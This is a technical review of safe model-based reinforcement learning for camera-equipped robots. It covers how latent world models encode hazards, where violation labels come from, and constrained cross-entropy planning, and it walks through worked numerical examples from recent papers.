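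The reward term makes the latent state keep the information that determines the reward, such as the distance to the goal, even if the goal covers few pixels. For the cost term, the head predicts the probability of a violation. When the alarm sounds, the term is 4.6 if the head predicted 1% and 0.7 if it predicted 50%. The cost term therefore makes the latent state encode whether the robot is in a hazard now, but does not directly require it to encode the position of a hazard three metres away.

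That position can still affect a later cost term. If the alarm sounds when the hazard is out of view, training can adjust how the model carries information forward from the images that showed the hazard, but only if those images are in the same training sequence. Hogewind and colleagues use sequences of 10 steps and As and colleagues use 50, so an alarm 20 steps after the last sighting can shape the model's memory only in the 50-step sequences.

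The divergence term compares the encoder's estimate, made with the image, with the transition model's prediction, made without it. Minimising this term trains the transition model to predict the encoder's estimate and the encoder to leave out unpredictable details. If both are Gaussian distributions over a single number with the same standard deviation, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so a surprise of three standard deviations gives a divergence of 4.5. A hazard that comes into view round a corner is a surprise of this kind, and encoding it reduces the total loss only if the other terms fall by more than the divergence rises.

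Hafner and colleagues point out that this term trains predictions only one step ahead. A perfect one-step model would also predict perfectly over many steps, but if a model has limited capacity, the version that predicts best one step ahead may not predict best 15 steps ahead. They propose latent overshooting, which compares predictions made several steps earlier with the encoder's later estimates. It helped several of their models, although the final RSSM agent did not require it.

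### Predicting the next embedding instead of the image

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trains a latent dynamics model without an image head, which would use capacity to reconstruct details such as floor texture and shadows. An encoder turns each image into an embedding vector, and the latent state combines the current embedding with its recent changes, which can carry information about speed. A network predicts the next latent state and feeds its own predictions back in for several steps. It is trained to reduce the squared distance between these predictions and the states that the encoder computes from the real images.

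With that loss alone, an encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every image the same, useless embedding. Nath and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding a term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, which spreads them out. Another term encourages successive changes in the embedding to point in similar directions.

None of these terms involves the cost. Nath and colleagues train their constraint classifier afterwards on a frozen encoder, so the classifier cannot recover information about a hazard that the encoder has discarded. Hogewind and colleagues' loss includes a cost term that also trains the encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action.

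The evidence on whether to keep the image head is mixed. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), removing it reduced policy improvement on long robot-manipulation tasks. LeWorldModel, the model that Nath and colleagues build on, had planned better without it. The 2026 paper suggests that planning benefits from compact states while policy learning needs more detail, but this is a conjecture because the two results come from different models.

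### Whether a small hazard survives

A distant hazard might cover so few pixels that the model reaches a lower loss by ignoring it. Suppose the hazard covers 6 × 6 pixels and differs from the floor by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ² = 1, predicting plain floor there adds 36 × 3 × 0.5² / 2 = 13.5 to the image term. If the hazard is equally likely to be at any of the 4,096 pixel positions, recording its position adds only ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 to the divergence, so the total loss is lower when the model records it. For a hazard of 2 × 2 pixels, predicting plain floor adds only 1.5, so the loss on a single image is lower when the model leaves the hazard out.

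Encoding the hazard's position is more worthwhile over a sequence. If the hazard stays in view and moves predictably, encoding its position adds to the loss only once and lowers it by 1.5 at every step, which makes up for the addition after six steps. But the training signal is weak, because an average error of 0.1 across all 12,288 numbers contributes about 61 to the image term at each step, and most of the learning will go into reducing that.

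Experiments confirm that an object's size can affect how well a world model represents it. *StarWM* (2026) tests a world model that divides its attention over an 8 × 8 grid of image regions. As a stress test, it shrinks the simulated robot to a quarter of its usual area in two movement tasks, and it concludes that the grid is too coarse for objects it cannot locate cleanly. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) has no image head and is instead trained to reduce redundancy between parts of its representation. It clearly outperformed the models it was compared with on five tasks with small but critical objects. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) ties the latent state to features of local patches in future images. A 36-pixel hazard takes up less than 1% of a 64 × 64 image but more than half of an 8 × 8 patch.

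These papers measure task performance rather than safety. Adding a cost head makes a hazard count in training whatever its size, but only once the robot has set off the alarm. The image-based agents of As and colleagues and of Hogewind and colleagues stayed within their safety budgets on most Safety Gym tasks, so the hazards there were probably large enough for the learned state to retain. This is only weak evidence that it would retain something as small as a nail on a warehouse floor.

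### Estimating what the model has not learned

The randomness in zₜ represents chance, such as an obstacle that may turn either way. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models with different initial weights and often different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce, so their disagreement serves as the estimate. Training five models takes about five times the computation and memory of training one, which is a serious drawback for large image models.

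As and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). It trains one model, records how the weights move during training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws new sets of weights from it. SWAG normally averages weights over the last part of training on a fixed dataset. A robot's dataset keeps changing, so As and colleagues start averaging after 500 training steps, update the statistics every 200 steps, and give older weights less influence. They also vary the learning rate in cycles so that the weights range more widely. The samples still come from a single training run, so they may miss explanations of the data that training several models separately would reveal.

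SWAG also adds computation, because each of the five sampled models has to generate its own predicted futures. On the same hardware, Hogewind and colleagues took 13 hours 20 minutes to train As and colleagues' agent for a million steps and 10 hours 14 minutes to train their own. Their agent neither samples weights nor trains on predicted futures, so SWAG accounts for only part of the 30% difference.

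Neither method helps with a hazard if the images contain no information about it. All the models in an ensemble may then lack the same variable and make similar predictions.

### Hazards that the camera cannot show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations are not enough to tell whether a violation is happening now. In a prediction gap, a violation is visible once it happens but could not be foreseen from earlier observations. They built one task for each gap on a real robot arm.

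To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax below 72°C. An infrared camera could measure the temperature, but a colour camera mostly showed only whether the wax had melted. Using 180 recorded lifts, they trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. In each model, they then trained a safety filter that replaces the robot's action when it predicts a violation. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials with the filter that used infrared, but failed to lift it in 17 with the colour-only filter.

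To test the prediction gap, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. The camera images showed spilled rice but not the bottle's contents, while a touch sensor on the gripper gave some information about the contents. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made such a prediction for only one of the sequences that caused a spill.

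The missing sensor may not explain all of this optimism. Half of the training bottles were empty, so a well-calibrated model without touch should predict a spill with roughly 50% probability for a tilt that always spills a full bottle. The rice model also predicts one future instead of a distribution over several, which may have contributed.

#### Measuring the two gaps

To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the violation label from the encoded observation. They compare its average log loss with H(Y), the uncertainty about the label before any observation. The quantity 1 − (log loss)/H(Y) is a lower bound on the fraction of that uncertainty that the observation removes.

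| Task and sensor | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 22% | 87% | 63% |
| Wax, infrared | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Wax, both | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| Rice, colour | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch | 22% | 84% | 69% |
| Rice, both | 97% | 99.5% | 99% |

Plain accuracy makes the colour camera look adequate for the wax because a probe that always predicts "safe" scores highly when violations are rare. The same probe would get 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe cases. A linear probe may also remove little uncertainty because it is too simple, which is why the comparison with infrared matters. The wax figures are rough because the evaluation set was a tenth of 40 trajectories.

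The rice row for colour shows that a probe cannot find a prediction gap, because spills are almost perfectly identifiable from camera images after they happen. Kim and colleagues therefore also gave each model three time steps of history, had it predict 16 steps without further images, and compared the predicted safety outcomes with the real ones.

On the wax task, the two models missed violations about equally often, in 1.8% of cases with colour alone and 2.0% with both cameras. But the colour-only model falsely predicted a violation in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the two-camera model. In one recorded lift, it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. If the model predicts a violation whether the pan is lifted or stays in place, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift it.

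On the rice task, the two models had nearly identical overall scores of 0.988 and 0.991, where 1 is perfect. But when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times in four. An average over all recordings can hide a difference in prediction that is obvious on the robot.

A simulation in the same paper shows that an estimation gap can badly mislead a policy. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but its colour image shows overheating only after the vehicle has left. The colour-only safety policy learned to stop inside the region, where the overheating stays hidden, while the policy trained with infrared images accelerated out.

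#### Remedies and their price

Kim and colleagues' remedy for the estimation gap uses the infrared camera only in training, when the model has to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. This adds no information to the colour images, and the model still could not estimate the wax's temperature (the probe score stayed low, at 15%). But it learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, and its predictions improved. The filter built on it lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

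To address the prediction gap, they changed the predicted spill probability at which the robot stops pouring, without changing the model. They chose this limit from 50 recorded spills so that about 12% of spills would get through, which gave 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. In new trials, both robots let 14% of full bottles spill, but the colour-only robot poured from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch. The calibration made the colour-only robot as safe as the other by making it refuse most harmless pours. It also assumes that new spills resemble the recorded ones, which may stop being true once the robot's policy changes.

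### The box in PointPush1

In PointPush1, the Safety Gym task of pushing a box to a goal, the hidden information concerns the task more than the constraint. The agent developed by As and colleagues met the budget of 25 with an average cost of 21.4, but its reward was only 0.314. An earlier Lagrangian method used simulated lidar, which the box does not block. It also met the budget and earned about 3.5 times as much reward, but it used at least five times as much training.

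An agent trained without the constraint also failed, so the constraint was not the cause. As and colleagues then made the box partly transparent, so that the goal stayed visible behind it, and the agent learned the task safely. This supports their explanation that the agent had failed because the opaque box hid the goal. Hogewind and colleagues, whose agent failed in the same way, did not run this test.

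A good memory could in principle have solved the problem, since the camera can see the goal before the robot pushes and the goal stays still during the push. Neither model learned to use that information well enough. A low cost doesn't show that the latent state is good, because an agent that doesn't know where to push may meet its budget by achieving little.

### Checks before training a policy

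In Hogewind and colleagues' training schedule, the robot takes 60,000 steps of random actions, and the model then trains for 30,000 steps before policy learning begins. A natural time to check the model is just before policy learning. The checks need whole episodes held out of the model's training, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical, and testing on neighbours of training frames would make the model look better than it is.

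The probe should be tested on both the full latent state and single encoded images. If it detects violations from the latent state but not from a single image, the memory is supplying information that the image lacks. If it fails on both, and a probe that also uses an extra sensor does much better, the robot needs that sensor at least during training. For small hazards, the designer can train a second probe to predict the position of the nearest hazard and plot its error against the number of pixels the hazard covers.

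The test should run predictions without images for as many steps as the policy will use, which is 15 for As and colleagues' agent. It should count missed violations and false alarms separately, and give separate results for episodes that end in a violation and for actions that avoid one, where the wax filter failed. A further useful check is whether the models in an ensemble, or the SWAG samples, disagree more where the real prediction error is larger. If they don't, their agreement is not evidence of safety.

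Nath and colleagues add a numerical bound on the error. For each held-out transition, they divide the squared prediction error by a learned estimate of its usual size in that state, then sort the n ratios. To keep the chance of exceeding the bound at any point in T steps to at most δ, they use the ratio at position (n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, the bound is infinite. A finite bound with at most a 10% chance of being exceeded over 15 steps therefore requires at least 149 held-out transitions, and lowering that chance to 1% requires at least 1,499.

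This bound holds only if errors during use resemble those in the held-out data, and a new policy will take the robot to places that random actions never reached. Nath and colleagues therefore fit an ellipsoid around the held-out latent states and keep the planner inside it. An agent that has to explore beyond that region needs new held-out episodes from its current policy, and the checks must be repeated on them.

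## Choosing the violation signal and learning to predict it

A robot that can predict its next latent states also needs to predict which of them violate the constraint. It does this with a cost model trained on states labelled safe or unsafe. The labels can come from a sensor or from people, and this choice determines which mistakes the cost model is likely to make.

### Signals from a sensor

A 0/1 alarm, such as a bumper switch, takes no human time and labels every step the robot makes. But it doesn't measure the distance to a hazard, and it may go off late, which makes some labels wrong. If a robot moves 10 cm per step and the alarm lags by three steps, the labels shift every hazard 30 cm along the robot's path, so the first 30 cm of the hazard is marked safe and 30 cm of harmless floor beyond it is marked unsafe.

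A graded signal, such as a range reading or a temperature, gives early warning, unlike the alarm, but its value may not reflect how dangerous the situation is. For example, a distance of 50 cm is safe for a parked robot but too short for one that needs 75 cm to stop.

A camera gives no such reading, but *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) constructs one from images. It measures the cosine similarity between the robot's latent state and the encoding of an image of a failure, which a user can supply at run time. Similarity between the world model's raw embeddings often didn't match what a user would call close to failure, so *AnySafe* trains a further network, with supervision, to map the embeddings into a space where it matches better. A graded signal made this way still depends on someone deciding which situations count as similar.

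### Asking people

People can judge violations that no sensor detects. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) test this on a simulated driving game where the car should cover as much track as possible and stay off the grass. The agent receives images and has neither a dynamics model nor a reward function.

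A person first plays 600 episodes of the game, mostly safely but with some unsafe driving, and a world model learns from the recordings. The person then drives inside the world model for about five minutes, going onto the grass on purpose. The program cuts these imagined drives into 20-step clips and shows them in pairs. For each pair it asks whether the first clip is safe and whether the second one is. Only if both are safe does it ask which is better. The safety answers are the "justifications" of the title, and together the answers set a label μ, the target probability that the first clip is the better one:

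| Answers | μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

A reward model assigns a number to every step, and these add up to totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the totals into a probability:

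P(first is better) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training brings this probability close to μ. For μ = 0.75, the fit is exact when R₁ − R₂ = ln 3, or about 1.1. For μ = 1, no finite difference gives an exact fit, so training keeps pushing the totals of safe and unsafe clips apart. In the game, a planner chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The answers therefore never become a separate constraint with a cost function and a budget, so the planner can still cut across the grass if it predicts enough reward on the other side. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that a reward model trained this way must prioritise safety. Their proof shows that the safety answers influence the model more while its predictions are uncertain, but this does not limit the number of violations. A pair of unsafe clips also always gets the label 0.5, so the model cannot learn from such a pair that touching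 the kerb is better than spinning off the track.

Answering 500 pairs with the safety questions took about 66 minutes, only four minutes more than without them. Over ten trials, the car trained with these questions spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for turns, and its task score fell. Plain preferences raised the task score compared with labelling single frames, but had no obvious effect on safety. A conventional agent that learned in the game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The new method needed no driving on the grass after the initial recordings, although those recordings contained some unsafe driving.

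The method tolerates some kinds of human error much better than others. Randomly changing 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm, but performance collapsed once more than about 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong. Two annotators disagreed on only 2% of the unsafe pairs that both had answered. However, both had skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the world model had rendered them badly and partly because they were debatable, so the 2% leaves out many of the hardest judgements.

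A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars, and gives each kind of violation its own label weight. When the weight for grass was slightly higher than the weight for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Someone has to tune these weights, which brings back the guesswork about penalties that a cost budget was meant to remove.

One can instead fit a separate cost function to preferences, but comparisons alone don't determine its level. Total costs of 2 and 5 give the same Bradley–Terry probability as totals of 102 and 105, but only the first pair is within a budget of 25. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adds that real costs often have a heavy tail, with a few episodes having far higher costs than the rest. The standard model then underestimates the expected cost, and the resulting policy takes too many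 risks. Asking whether a clip is safe, as Kazantzidis and colleagues do, fixes at least one point on the scale.

### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

Someone who cannot state a safety limit may still be able to drive the robot safely. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the limit from such demonstrations, which need not contain any violations. But many constraints fit the same demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a feasible cost set containing all cost functions consistent with the expert's behaviour.

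Part of the ambiguity comes from places that nobody visited. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) give their algorithm 20 routes across a 6 × 6 grid. Half come from a traveller who likes grass and half from one who likes rocks, and neither may enter water. The algorithm considers only unvisited cells, and forbids a cell if ruling out the routes through it makes the recorded routes sufficiently more probable. It correctly forbade the water, but also several harmless cells that neither traveller had any reason to cross.

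The expert's goals are another source of ambiguity. A driver who goes round a lawn may be obeying a rule or avoiding the bumps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations.

Even with complete data and a known reward, demonstrations of the best safe policy cannot reveal which of two constraints the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) compares the failure set, where a violation is happening, with the larger set of states from which a violation has become inevitable. Any policy that stays out of the larger set also stays out of the failure set inside it, and a policy that never fails can never enter a state from which failure is inevitable. The two constraints therefore allow exactly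 the same policies, so the best safe policy and its demonstrations are the same under both.

Qadri and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated car and a round obstacle. From about 200 navigation tasks, their algorithm inferred a larger forbidden region for a sluggish car than for an agile one, although the obstacle was the same. A constraint learned from the sluggish car would keep the agile one farther from the obstacle than necessary.

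*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a known reward to separate forbidden states from merely unattractive ones. The method learns the dynamics from the demonstrations, randomly alters the actions in a short segment of one, and predicts the resulting trajectory. If this trajectory would earn more reward than the expert's and the expert was optimal, it must violate the constraint somewhere. It can then serve as a synthetic unsafe example without being run on a robot. The harmless cells in Shah and colleagues' grid would not be marked unsafe this way unless crossing them earned more reward. The method also requires the learned constraint to explain the demonstrations. Where the expert passes up reward, the constraint should be what blocks further improvement.

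In four simulated mazes, the predicted unsafe area overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method reached 0.43, even though it also used data from policies that might have broken the constraint. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraint committed between 35% and 97% fewer violations than those trained with the earlier method's constraint. A four-legged robot that had to stay out of a blocked area still averaged about 15 violating steps per 1,000.

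Some of the synthetic labels are probably wrong. An altered stretch only has to break the constraint at one step, but training raises the predicted constraint value averaged over all its steps, including safe ones. The dynamics model that generates the stretch was trained only on expert driving, so it is least reliable where the expert never went. The main method also needs a differentiable reward function, which the camera robot lacks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead requests further demonstrations that are likely to narrow the constraint down. Its tests included a real robot arm with seven joints.

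### Why accuracy hides missed hazards

Whatever the source of the labels, a robot that mostly behaves well records few violations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded states are unsafe. A cost model that always answers "safe" is 99% accurate and finds no hazards at all. Two other measures are more useful: recall, the share of unsafe states that the model detects, and the false-alarm rate, the share of safe states that it wrongly flags. With 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, the counts are:

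| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe states | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 safe states | 198 | 9,702 |

This model is 98% accurate, which makes it less accurate than the useless one. It raises 293 alarms, of which 95, about a third, are correct. A planner that rejects any plan with an alarm will therefore reject many safe plans. If errors are independent, a plan through eight safe states raises no alarm with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so the planner rejects about 15% of such plans. It rejects about 26% of plans through 15 safe states.

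Real errors cluster, and false alarms are likely to gather round the edges of hazards. The planner may reject nearly every plan there, and the robot may freeze. The five missed states might all belong to one hazard that the model fails to detect, and a planner searching for reward tends to find such errors. The 100 unsafe states may also contain less information than 100 independent examples would. If they come from four crossings of 25 steps each, the model was trained on only four encounters with a hazard.

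### Remedies for rare violations

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each unsafe state, here by 99, so that both classes count equally. The model can then no longer achieve a low loss by predicting that every state is safe. But the weight also multiplies the predicted odds of a violation by 99, so a state with a true violation probability of 1% gets a prediction of 50%. Adding up these predictions over an episode would greatly overstate the expected cost, so anyone comparing the sum with a budget must first divide each prediction's odds by 99. A safe state mislabelled as unsafe also counts as much as 99 correctly labelled safe states.

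Liu and colleagues put safe and unsafe data in separate buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. This inflates the predicted probabilities in the same way as reweighting. It also leaves safe data unused, possibly including states just outside a hazard, which are the most important to distinguish from those inside.

Liu and colleagues used LightGBM as their classifier, which builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. They used 400 small trees and chose the method because it handles class imbalance well and needs little computation. Each split in a tree uses one number, which suits the object coordinates they used as inputs because a single coordinate is far more informative than a single pixel. The trees can take a latent state as input, but they provide no gradient for training the encoder. It is unclear how much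 the trees helped, since the planners that Liu and colleagues compared most directly all used the same classifier.

Lowering the alarm threshold requires no retraining. If a missed violation does as much harm as 99 false alarms, the robot should treat a state as unsafe once its violation probability reaches 1%. Alternatively, the designer can set the threshold from held-out failures, as Agrawal and colleagues do for their similarity measure. For a recall of at least 1 − α, the threshold must catch (1 − α)(N + 1) of the N failures, rounded up. With 100 failures and a target of 95%, that means 96. Like Kim and colleagues' limit for pouring, this threshold is only as reliable as the recorded failures, which may be frames from just four crossings. It also does not limit false alarms. If the model gives a hazard a lower violation probability than most of the safe floor, a threshold low enough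 to catch the hazard will also flag most of the safe floor.

A cost head trained with the world model can improve that ranking because its errors also change the encoder, but it has little influence when violations are rare. A head that predicts 1% everywhere has an average cost loss of 0.056 per step, so perfect predictions would reduce the total loss by at most that much. The image term in the earlier small-hazard example was about a thousand times larger. Giving the whole cost term a larger weight increases its influence without distorting the probabilities, whereas extra weight on unsafe states alone distorts them as before. None of these remedies provides information about a kind of hazard that is missing from the data.

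### From the present violation to future cost

Even a perfect cost model would not be enough, because a robot can be outside every hazard but already unable to avoid one. Suppose a robot moves 10 cm per step and needs 15 steps of steady braking to stop, which takes about 75 cm. If it starts braking 65 cm from a hazard, it covers 59 cm in eight steps and crosses the edge at the tenth. An eight-step plan, the length that Liu and colleagues used, would therefore contain no violation. They suggest that future work should give the cost model a measure of risk over more than one step.

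A safety critic provides such a measure. It estimates the total future cost C(s) of following the current policy from state s, and it learns from the relation

C(sₜ) = E[cₜ₊₁ + C(sₜ₊₁)]

The cost of a violation first raises the critic's estimate for the state just before it, then for earlier states along the route, one by one. In the braking example, the cost model correctly predicts 0 at the start, while an accurate critic predicts at least 6, since the robot is in the hazard from step 10 to step 15. An eight-step plan ends before the robot reaches the hazard, but adding the critic's estimate for the plan's last state would account for the later violations.

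The critic's estimates go out of date when the policy changes. If the robot learns to brake earlier, the same stretch of floor leads to less future cost, although the hazard hasn't moved and the cost model's labels remain correct. Qadri and colleagues draw a similar comparison for constraints inferred from demonstrations, where a region of inevitable failure resembles a value function, which depends on the dynamics, more than a reward function. Such a constraint already accounts for future failure, but it may be wrong for a robot with different dynamics.

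Agrawal and colleagues use a different forward-looking quantity, the safety value. Let ℓ(z) be positive when the latent state z is safe and negative when it is a failure. Without discounting, the safety value is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next latent state. It records the worst point on the route under the policy that avoids failure best, whereas the critic adds up the cost under the policy the robot actually follows. For a robot that is 1 m from the hazard and habitually brakes too late, the critic predicts a cost, but the safety value is still positive because braking now would prevent the violation. The critic therefore suits a budget on total cost, and the safety value suits a requirement of no violations.

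Both also inherit the errors of the model that labels the states. Suppose a critic learns from a cost model's 0/1 predictions, which have 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. A policy that spends 10 steps of a 1,000-step episode in hazards then appears to spend about 29 there. With a budget of 25 steps, the agent would give up reward to correct a policy already well within the limit.

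## Planning with a learned model and a learned constraint

Liu and colleagues' 2020 planner uses a learned dynamics model and a learned cost model to search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward among those with no predicted constraint violation.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) makes a short plan at every step and uses only the beginning of it. The robot observes its state, searches for the best sequence of the next H actions, carries out the first action, then observes and plans again. The search solves

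maximise Σ γᵗ r(sₜ₊₁) subject to c(sₜ₊₁) = 0 at every step of the plan

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. This constraint is stricter than a cost budget, since the plan may contain no predicted violation at all, whatever d is.

The robots that Liu and colleagues used take two numbers per action, so an eight-step plan has 16 numbers. Trying ten values for each would mean comparing 10^16 plans. Their decision-tree cost model has no gradient to guide the search, so they sample plans instead.

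### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) begins with a Gaussian distribution over plans, which has a mean and a variance for each of the 16 numbers. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 500 plans from the distribution.
2. Predict the result of each plan and give it a score.
3. Keep the 12 plans with the best scores, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.

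The next 500 plans therefore resemble the best of the last 500. In the 2020 experiments, the search stops after about eight rounds, or earlier if the best plans have become nearly identical.

Plain CEM has no constraint. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added one by tracking expected cost separately from reward, and used the method to search for policy parameters. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to action sequences and replace the expected cost with a worst-case cost.

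### The robust version

The robust cross-entropy method (RCE) uses an ensemble of B dynamics models, four for the Point robot and five for the Car. Each member is a neural network trained on 80% of the data. For each sampled plan, every member starts from the robot's present state and predicts its own path, giving B paths per plan. The planner then calculates

reward = Σ γᵗ × (average over members of r)

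cost = Σ βᵗ × (maximum over members of c)

If one path out of four enters a hazard at some step, the average cost at that step is 0.25, but the maximum is 1, so the planner treats the plan as unsafe. The planner can use the average for reward, where the same caution isn't necessary.

The planner next selects the feasible plans, which are those with no predicted violation on any path. It ranks them by reward and keeps the best 12, or all of them if there are fewer. If no plan is feasible, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. It then refits the Gaussian to the kept plans and starts the next round. After the last round, it returns the kept plan with the highest reward, and the robot carries out that plan's first action. With four members, choosing one action can take 500 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 128,000 one-step predictions.

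The discount β matters only when no plan is feasible. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.4, so a violation at the first step counts as 1, and violations at all seven later steps add up to about 0.67. The robot therefore chooses a plan that enters the hazard at the second step and stays there over one that touches it only at the first. This makes some sense under MPC, because the robot will replan before the second step and may find a way out. But if the robot has too much momentum to stop, this choice only postpones the violation.

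### Why not a penalty?

A simpler planner subtracts a large penalty λ from the reward for each predicted violation and runs ordinary CEM. Liu and colleagues used this planner as a baseline, with the same models.

Suppose for simplicity that a plan is a single heading, and that a hazard covers every heading from −5° to +15°. In the first round only five of the sampled headings avoid it, all at about −20°. The penalised method has 12 elite places to fill, so it takes those five and seven unsafe headings, say at +10°. The new mean is

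(5 × (−20°) + 7 × 10°) / 12 = −2.5°

which is inside the hazard. A larger λ makes no difference, because there aren't enough safe headings to fill the places. The robust method keeps only the five safe headings, and its new mean is −20°.

The penalised method may recover. Its elites have a standard deviation of about 15°, so about 55% of the next round's headings miss the hazard, more than enough to fill the 12 elite places. But if λ is smaller than the extra reward for crossing the hazard, the method selects the unsafe headings again, however many safe ones there are. Recovery is also harder when a plan has 16 numbers instead of one, because the plan has to be safe at all eight steps.

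The advantage depends on letting the elite group shrink. The version of constrained CEM in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) switches to the lowest-cost plans whenever there are too few feasible plans to fill the elite group. In this example, it would keep the five safe headings and the seven least costly unsafe ones. If those seven were at +10°, the mean of all twelve would also be −2.5°. However, this version never fits a distribution to just two or three plans.

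Even after filtering, averaging safe elites can produce an unsafe plan. If six safe elites pass the hazard on the left at −20° and six pass it on the right at +20°, their mean is 0°, which goes through the middle of the hazard. RCE avoids this problem by returning a plan it has sampled and checked, rather than the mean. Planners that return the mean need to check it separately.

### The 2020 results

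Liu and colleagues tested the RCE planner in Safety Gym with three random seeds per task and counted violations over the first 10,000 training steps. They compared it with two penalised planners, one that used CEM and one that drew 5,000 random plans and picked the best.

| Task | RCE | CEM with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
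| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE had the fewest violations on every task but earned slightly less reward. On PointGoal2, the more crowded Point task, its advantage in violations shrank from about elevenfold to about threefold, and it still had 231 violations in 10,000 steps.

On PointGoal1, the model-based planners converged after 5,000 steps, while trust region policy optimisation, a model-free method that ignores the constraint, needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues say the planners are 80 times more data-efficient, but the ratio of their step counts is 800.

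These results are six years old and come from an easier setting than the camera robot's. The robots received object coordinates, so the results do not cover images, though other researchers later tested the planner on them. The counts include the early violations that the paper accepts. Eight steps are too few for a robot that needs 15 to stop.

### When no sampled plan is safe

A sampling planner may find no feasible plan by chance, even when a safe one exists. If one plan in a thousand is safe, 500 samples miss every safe plan with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the planner then uses its fallback. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, points out that a sampler cannot distinguish this case from one in which no safe plan exists.

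Drawing more samples only reduces failures caused by unlucky sampling. Younger ran constrained CEM (the cross-entropy method) on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 with 65,536 plans per round, using models learned from recorded data. Episodes ended at the first violation, which happened in about 25% of them. A related sampler, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), gives better plans more weight in the refit, but it did no better. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it with the constraint imposed at each step. It failed in 21% of episodes, a difference that could be due to chance.

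For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that already broke the safety condition in the model, so few of these failures came from a hazard that the model had missed. Instead, the robot had reached a position from which the planner found no acceptable plan, and it had no backup controller. This is an encouraging result for the learned constraint, but Younger trained it on measured distances to the nearest hazard, which the camera robot doesn't have.

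A safety margin around each hazard helps until it rules out too many plans. With Younger's planner on PointGoal1, widening the margin from zero to 0.5 m cut the episode failure rate from 57% to 7%, but the return at 0.5 m was only a third of its peak. On the more crowded PointGoal2, the failure rate fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the planner often found no plan that kept the required distance.

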